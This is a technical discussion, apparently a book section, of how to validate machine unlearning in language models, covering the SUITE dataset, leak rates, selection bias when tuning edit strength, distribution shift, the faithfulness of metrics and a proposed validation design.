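Peleg and colleagues built SUITE, a dataset for training and testing edits, to check narrow forgetting and broad retention separately. It covers 25 facts on each of four topics: the *Challenger* disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. It has three types of question about each fact. A direct question names the topic (how many seconds after liftoff did the *Challenger* break apart?). A reverse question states the fact and asks for the topic. An indirect question identifies the topic through clues such as its date, and appears only in the test. Every question has 15 wordings, and different language models wrote the training and test versions.

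The questions that test what the model should still know fall into 16 tiers, from the shuttle's other flights to distant accidents and space missions. Training uses half of the questions in the first 11 tiers and none from the last five. Some questions are worded like those about the topic to be forgotten but ask about something else, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 meters. Others share a word with the topic, such as one about the Dodge Challenger.

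To see what a simpler validation would miss, Peleg and colleagues trained with six methods on a reduced dataset modeled on an earlier benchmark. The dataset contains only direct questions about the disaster, and its retention questions are rewordings of questions from the edit's own retain set. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama-3.2-3B still answered correctly. PDU, from Entesari and colleagues, limits the retain loss, and JensUn is an earlier method that trains the model to refuse.

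| Edit | Disaster: direct questions | Disaster: any question | Neighbors: trained questions | Neighbors: new questions | The shuttle's other flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 100 | 27.7 | 36.0 | 44 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 16 | 44.9 | 13.6 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 76.5 | 20.8 | 16 |
| PDU | 12 | 92 | 46.4 | 24.0 | 12 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 26.1 | 37.6 | 0 |
| JensUn | 0 | 12 | 26.9 | 36.0 | 0 |
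| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 | 24.1 | 32.0 | 0 |

A team using only the simpler test would wrongly conclude that NPO removed most of the target and nearly tripled the model's accuracy on neighbors. That accuracy rose because the edit's training included the test questions. On new questions about the same topics, accuracy fell by two fifths, and the model still gave nearly every fact about the disaster when asked reverse questions.

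The last column shows the effect of choosing neighbors that are too distant. The reduced retain set covered other space missions but not the shuttle itself, and four of the six edits removed every correct answer about its other flights. This damage did not show up on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, where accuracy was between 56.7 and 58.5 percent for all six edits, compared with 58.0 before. RMU had in effect trained the model to react to the word "Challenger". The model produced gibberish for all ten questions that contained the word, including those about the car and the ocean trench, but gave plausible-looking answers when the word was in lowercase.

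Better training data reduced these failures. With the full SUITE training set and retuning, the share of facts that leaked through at least one question fell from 96 to 12 percent for NPO and from 92 to 36 percent for PDU, but RMU still leaked every fact. The retention score for gradient difference rose from 23.8 to 45.2, compared with 51.1 for the unedited model.

JensUn++, which Peleg and colleagues developed alongside the dataset, trains the model to answer forget questions with a polite refusal and to keep its original word probabilities on everything else. Like NGDiff, it rescales the forget loss at each step so that neither goal dominates, but it still applies the user's weights on the two goals. Half of the time, training inserts the beginning of the old answer before the refusal, so that the model learns to stop partway through an answer and refuse. Without this step, 48 percent of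 the facts leaked on the test even though the training loss was below one millionth, so the training loss would have been useless for choosing the strength.

When Llama-3.2-3B had to forget all four topics in turn, JensUn++ left 3 percent of the facts accessible and lowered the retention score from 53.2 to 51.6. With JensUn, 14 percent of the facts remained accessible, and the model answered 77 percent of the forget questions with gibberish. But JensUn++ still lowered accuracy in the nearest tier from 44.0 to 38.7 percent, even with near neighbors in the retain set.

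### The best of many settings

If a team tries many settings and reports the best score, part of that score is luck. Suppose 20 strengths all have a true leak rate of 5 percent, and the team measures each on a separate set of 200 prompts. The lowest of the 20 measured rates will average about 2.4 percent. Testing all the strengths on the same prompts makes their measured rates tend to rise and fall together, which reduces this bias but does not eliminate it.

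Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that the bias from judging a model on the same cases used to select it can be as large as the differences between learning algorithms. They also argued that low variance in a selection score matters as much as lack of bias. They recommend repeating the entire selection within each training portion, so that the cases used to judge the selected model have no influence on choosing it.

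Peleg and colleagues tuned every method on the *Challenger* test questions and then used the same settings for all four topics. For most methods, the tuning score was a poor forecast of leakage across the four topics. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share of facts that leaked rose from 4 percent on the tuning topic to an average of 38 percent over all four topics for gradient difference, from 12 to 29 percent for NPO, and from 0 to 14 percent for JensUn. For PDU, it fell slightly, from 36 to 33 percent. Selection luck may have contributed to these changes, but so may differences in difficulty between topics and later edits disturbing earlier ones.

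The edit itself also varies by chance. In the team's search over settings for gradient difference, the share of facts that leaked fell from 68 percent to zero when the weight on the retain loss rose from 0.5 to 1, even though a higher weight should weaken the removal. The share then rose to 4 percent at a weight of 2 and 60 percent at 5. The initial drop is too large to come from the choice of test questions, so adding questions wouldn't fix the problem. The team would have to repeat the edit with different random seeds and compare averages.

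Using a language model as the judge adds more noise. Peleg and colleagues looked for settings that scored at least 40 percent when the judge compared the edited model's answers with the original's. Swapping the order of the two answers produced conflicting verdicts in 55 percent of the comparisons, excluding those that were ties both times, so they counted a win only when the judge preferred the same answer in both orders. But the score still comes from 100 prompts, so a setting at 38 percent and one at 42 percent are hard to tell apart.

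For ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to many datasets of the same size better than it estimates the error of the one model in hand, as Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) prove in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?* The usual confidence intervals also tend to be too narrow, because every example is used for both training and testing. A developer releases one edited model, and edits vary a lot between runs, so someone has to test the released model rather than rely only on an average over hypothetical edits.

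The selection score can also leave out part of the goal. Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU and gave each 27 tuning trials. They selected settings using only their forgetting and usefulness scores, because their privacy measures require a retrained model, which a real developer wouldn't have. Higher is better in every column, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three.

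| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

After a deletion request, a model should forget about as much as the retrained model does, which is 0.31. Methods that went far past that level did badly on privacy, yet a selection rule that always ranks more forgetting higher tends to pick such settings. The overall score also rewards forgetting beyond that level, which is why the retrained model gets only 0.58. Dorna and colleagues found that other ways of ranking the methods gave very different orders.

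### When requests differ from the test prompts

Validation finds the best setting for prompts like the validation prompts, which might not be the best setting for the prompts the model receives in use. We can calculate how far apart the two settings might be for *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a penalty λ on the squared size of the coefficients. Closed-form editing has the same structure, with the preservation weight μ as the penalty.

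When the test data resemble the training data, there are good ways to set λ. In a standard case where the true coefficients have no preferred direction, the best λ is the number of predictors per observation, divided by the signal-to-noise ratio. With 100 predictors, 200 observations and a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, it is 0.25. *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (Timmermans and Alvarez, 2026) gives a procedure that also accounts for the direction of the coefficients in a particular sample. It needs only one or two preliminary regressions, and its error on synthetic data was close to the lowest possible. But its stated aim is to minimize error on new data from the same distribution.

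Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, study ridge regression when the test distribution differs from the training distribution. They distinguish *covariate shift*, where the inputs change but their relation to the outcome doesn't, from *regression shift*, where that relation changes. Either shift can make the best penalty negative, meaning the estimate should be larger than the unpenalized one.

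In a simplified case where the predictors are uncorrelated and have equal variance in the sample, ridge regression multiplies every least-squares coefficient by 1/(1 + λ). With the numbers above, λ = 0.25 gives a factor of 0.8. If the true coefficients when the model is used are 1.5 times those behind the training data, the best factor becomes 1.2, or λ ≈ −0.17. Measuring errors in units of the squared length of the original true coefficients, the validation estimate for the factor of 0.8 would be 0.20, but the actual error would be 0.65, compared with 0.45 at the best factor.

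Patil and colleagues prove that shifting the covariance of the test inputs doesn't change the best λ when the true coefficients have no preferred direction. A team that knows only that its users' prompts differ from its test prompts can't tell whether its strength is too high, too low or still right.

One likely difference between validation and real use of a model edit is how closely the material to remove is mixed with the material to keep. Standard TOFU tasks remove entire authors, so each text about an author is either forgotten or kept in full. A real request might concern the private details in a biography that also describes someone's career. Wu and colleagues found that individual facts were significantly harder to remove when the model had learned them in the same passages as facts to keep. A strength tuned on whole authors may therefore be wrong for the biography.

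The most direct remedy is to validate on real requests or weight the test prompts by how often users are likely to ask each kind of question. If nobody knows the mix of questions, the team can calculate the loss under several plausible mixes and avoid strengths that do very badly under any of them. A sample of real prompts after release would show which mix was closest to actual use.

### Rare failures and repeated answers

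An average leak rate can be low even though most facts are still accessible. Suppose each of 15 wordings of a question gets the forbidden answer 5 percent of the time, so the average leak rate is 5 percent. If the wordings leak independently, 54 percent of the facts leak through at least one of them. Peleg and colleagues therefore count a fact as forgotten only if none of its questions, in any wording, reveals it.

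This stricter score can only get worse as the number of wordings grows, so scores from tests of different sizes aren't comparable. It is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly reports a leak 1 percent of the time and each fact has 45 questions, a fully forgotten fact would have a 36 percent chance of counting as known. A team that trusted this judge would keep raising the strength after the knowledge was already gone.

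Peleg and colleagues use the average to measure retained knowledge, which can make local damage look small. When JensUn++ removed the four topics from Ministral-3-3B, the overall retention score fell from 53.1 to 50.1, but accuracy in the nearest tier fell from 38.7 to 29.3 percent. Reporting each tier separately is a simple correction.

Testing one answer per prompt creates a similar error. Suppose a model refuses a question 90 percent of the time and gives the forbidden answer otherwise. An evaluation that records only the most likely answer finds no leak, but if ten answers are sampled, there is a 65 percent chance that the forbidden answer will appear at least once. If users can regenerate an answer, the validation should sample several answers per prompt at the temperature the product will use and count a leak if any of them contains the forbidden answer.

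### Low scores from knowledge that is still there

A model may fail to answer a question even though its weights still contain the knowledge. Zhang and colleagues recovered such knowledge in tests covering six unlearning methods, three models and three benchmarks. If a team validates the removal of hazardous knowledge only with ordinary questions, it could therefore accept a strength or method that leaves the capability in place.

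Dorna and colleagues tested which metrics can detect this. They trained 30 versions of a small Llama model on the facts that models are meant to forget in TOFU, in varied formats, and 30 on similar material without those facts, so they knew which models had the knowledge. A metric is *faithful* if it gives higher scores to the models that have it. They measured faithfulness as the chance that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge outscores a randomly chosen one without it. A perfect metric gets 1, and a coin flip would get 0.5.

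They then examined roughly 400 unlearned models, bringing the total to more than 450. A *robust* metric should still classify a model as unlearned after its weights are stored at lower precision. When an unlearned model and a model that never had the knowledge both train on the forgotten facts, the metric also shouldn't recover faster for the unlearned model. The test for each metric excluded models that had lost more than 20 percent of their usefulness and models that the metric didn't classify as unlearned. The table shows five of the 12 metrics.

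| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness: lower precision | Robustness: further training | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Text overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership test (loss) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

*Extraction strength* is 1 minus the share of an answer that the model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. If it needs the first three words of ten, the score is 0.7. Text overlap is very common and much easier to compute, but about one time in five it ranks a model without the knowledge above a model with it. The membership test, which, like MUSE's privacy test, relies on prediction error, separates models with the knowledge from those without it well, but its result often reverses after a harmless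 change in precision.

This is the best available guide to choosing a validation score, but it covers one small model and one set of invented facts. It doesn't show that extraction strength would detect knowledge of how to do something, which a model can express in many different words. Extraction strength is also based only on the model's most likely continuation, so it misses leaks that appear in occasional samples. Since each metric had its own threshold for excluding models, the robustness scores come from somewhat different sets of models.

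Raising the strength may still only suppress knowledge rather than remove it. In the SUITE experiments, a tenfold increase in RMU's learning rate lowered the share of accessible facts from 96 to 76 percent. It also cut the retention score from 50.5 to 18.8 and MMLU from 57.7 to 23.5 percent, about the level of guessing. None of the strengths tried would have been acceptable, so the team would have needed a different method.

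### Comparing methods at equal retention

If one edit removes more and another preserves more, validation can't rank them without a weight on each goal. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, avoid choosing a weight by first bringing all methods to a similar level of retention. (This is a different team from the one behind the horse experiment.) They average the weights before and after the edit:

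θ_mixed = (1 − α) · θ_original + α · θ_edited

The model is the original at α = 0 and the full edit at α = 1. They search for the largest α at which the model keeps at least 90 percent of its original extraction strength on retained material (95 percent for Phi-1.5, a smaller model). Then they compare how much of the material meant to be forgotten remains. Like Dorna and colleagues, they chose extraction strength after testing several metrics for robustness.

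The table gives extraction strengths for Llama-2-7B after forgetting 5 percent of the TOFU authors. The original model scored 0.83 on retained authors and 0.77 on the authors to be forgotten. The second method adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text.

| Method | Full edit: retained | Full edit: forgotten | After mixing: retained | After mixing: forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
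| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

After mixing, gradient ascent is the worst of the four methods, because restoring the retained authors also restores nearly all of the forgotten ones. With NPO, mixing restores most of the lost retention and undoes very little of the removal. Ranking the methods by forgetting alone would put both gradient ascent and RMU above NPO.

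Mixing scales the whole edit by α, so it has the form of shrinkage toward the original model. But α depends on a retention floor, not on sampling noise. If two edits do the same damage at every α, they get the same α, even if one came from five examples and the other from 500. An edit that does no damage keeps α = 1, however poorly the team measured it. Because the method chooses α to limit damage, neither Stein's theorem nor empirical Bayes supports that choice.

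If removal and damage both grew in proportion to α, this comparison would rank methods by how much they remove per unit of damage, regardless of the strength each one used. In real models they don't grow so regularly. Stopping training early might produce a better model than any mixture of the original and final models, so a method that does badly after mixing may still do well at its own best strength.

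The matching was also imprecise. Ninety percent of the original retention score is 0.745, and three of the four methods in the table ended below it, possibly because the published search procedure returns the last α it tried, whether or not that value met the floor. Returning the largest value that passed would fix this. Wang and colleagues found that changing the floor did not change the order of the methods in their tests on 5 percent of the authors.

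But which method did better depended on how the questions were worded. When used to forget 1 percent of the authors, gradient difference left a strength of 0.03 on the original questions, compared with 0.13 for gradient ascent. On reworded questions, gradient ascent did better, leaving 0.02 compared with 0.19 for gradient difference.

Wang and colleagues also used the matched scores to recommend settings, including a retain weight of 2 for gradient difference. When the model had to forget 10 percent of the authors, a weight of 2 left 0.10 of the target and a weight of 4 left 0.32. At 5 percent the order reversed, with 0.34 for a weight of 2 and 0.09 for a weight of 4. A team that tuned on one of these tasks would have picked the worse of the two weights for the other.

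### A validation design

A sound design starts by dividing the data by fact and concept, so that all wordings of a retained fact stay in the same part. For a fixed list of facts to delete, the division could look like this:

| | For making the edit | For choosing the strength | For the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | every fact, some wordings | new wordings and reverse questions | new wordings and indirect questions |
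| Near neighbors | some | others | others again |
| Far neighbors | few | some | others |
| Shared words or forms | some | others | others again |
| Use | every edit | every candidate | once |

The near neighbors should include other facts about the same person, object or event, because those were damaged most in the SUITE experiments. Measuring overlap in the model's activations could reveal candidates that nobody would think to list.

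A developer that edits many concepts can use *nested selection* to check its rule for choosing a strength. Suppose it has 40 past targets and has tried ten strengths on each, which makes 400 edits. It sets aside eight targets, finds the strength with the lowest loss on the other 32, and records that strength's loss on the eight. It repeats this until each target has been set aside once. The average of the recorded losses estimates how well the rule works on a concept that had no part in the choice. The developer then applies the rule to all 40 targets to get the strength it will use. When each target has its own separate edit, nested selection requires no further edits, because the 400 already include every combination of target and strength. Peleg and colleagues report that training and evaluating one edit of a small model takes two and a quarter hours, so 400 such edits would take 900 hours.

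Before the final test, the team should repeat the chosen edit with several random seeds. If the results vary widely, the strength isn't reliable enough to recommend, even if one run looks excellent. The team should compare results using several sampled answers per prompt and score near and far neighbors separately. When the goal is to remove a capability, the team should also check whether the knowledge can be recovered.

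The final test then applies the stated risk limits to the exact model the developer plans to release, using fresh prompts that resemble real requests as closely as possible. Its effective sample size is the number of independent facts it covers. If none of 25 facts leaks, the true rate could still be as high as 11 percent at 95 percent confidence, however many wordings the team tried. Showing a rate below 1 percent at the same confidence would take leak-free prompts about 299 unrelated facts. If the model fails, the team can choose another strength, but the next candidate needs a new test set because the old one has influenced the choice.
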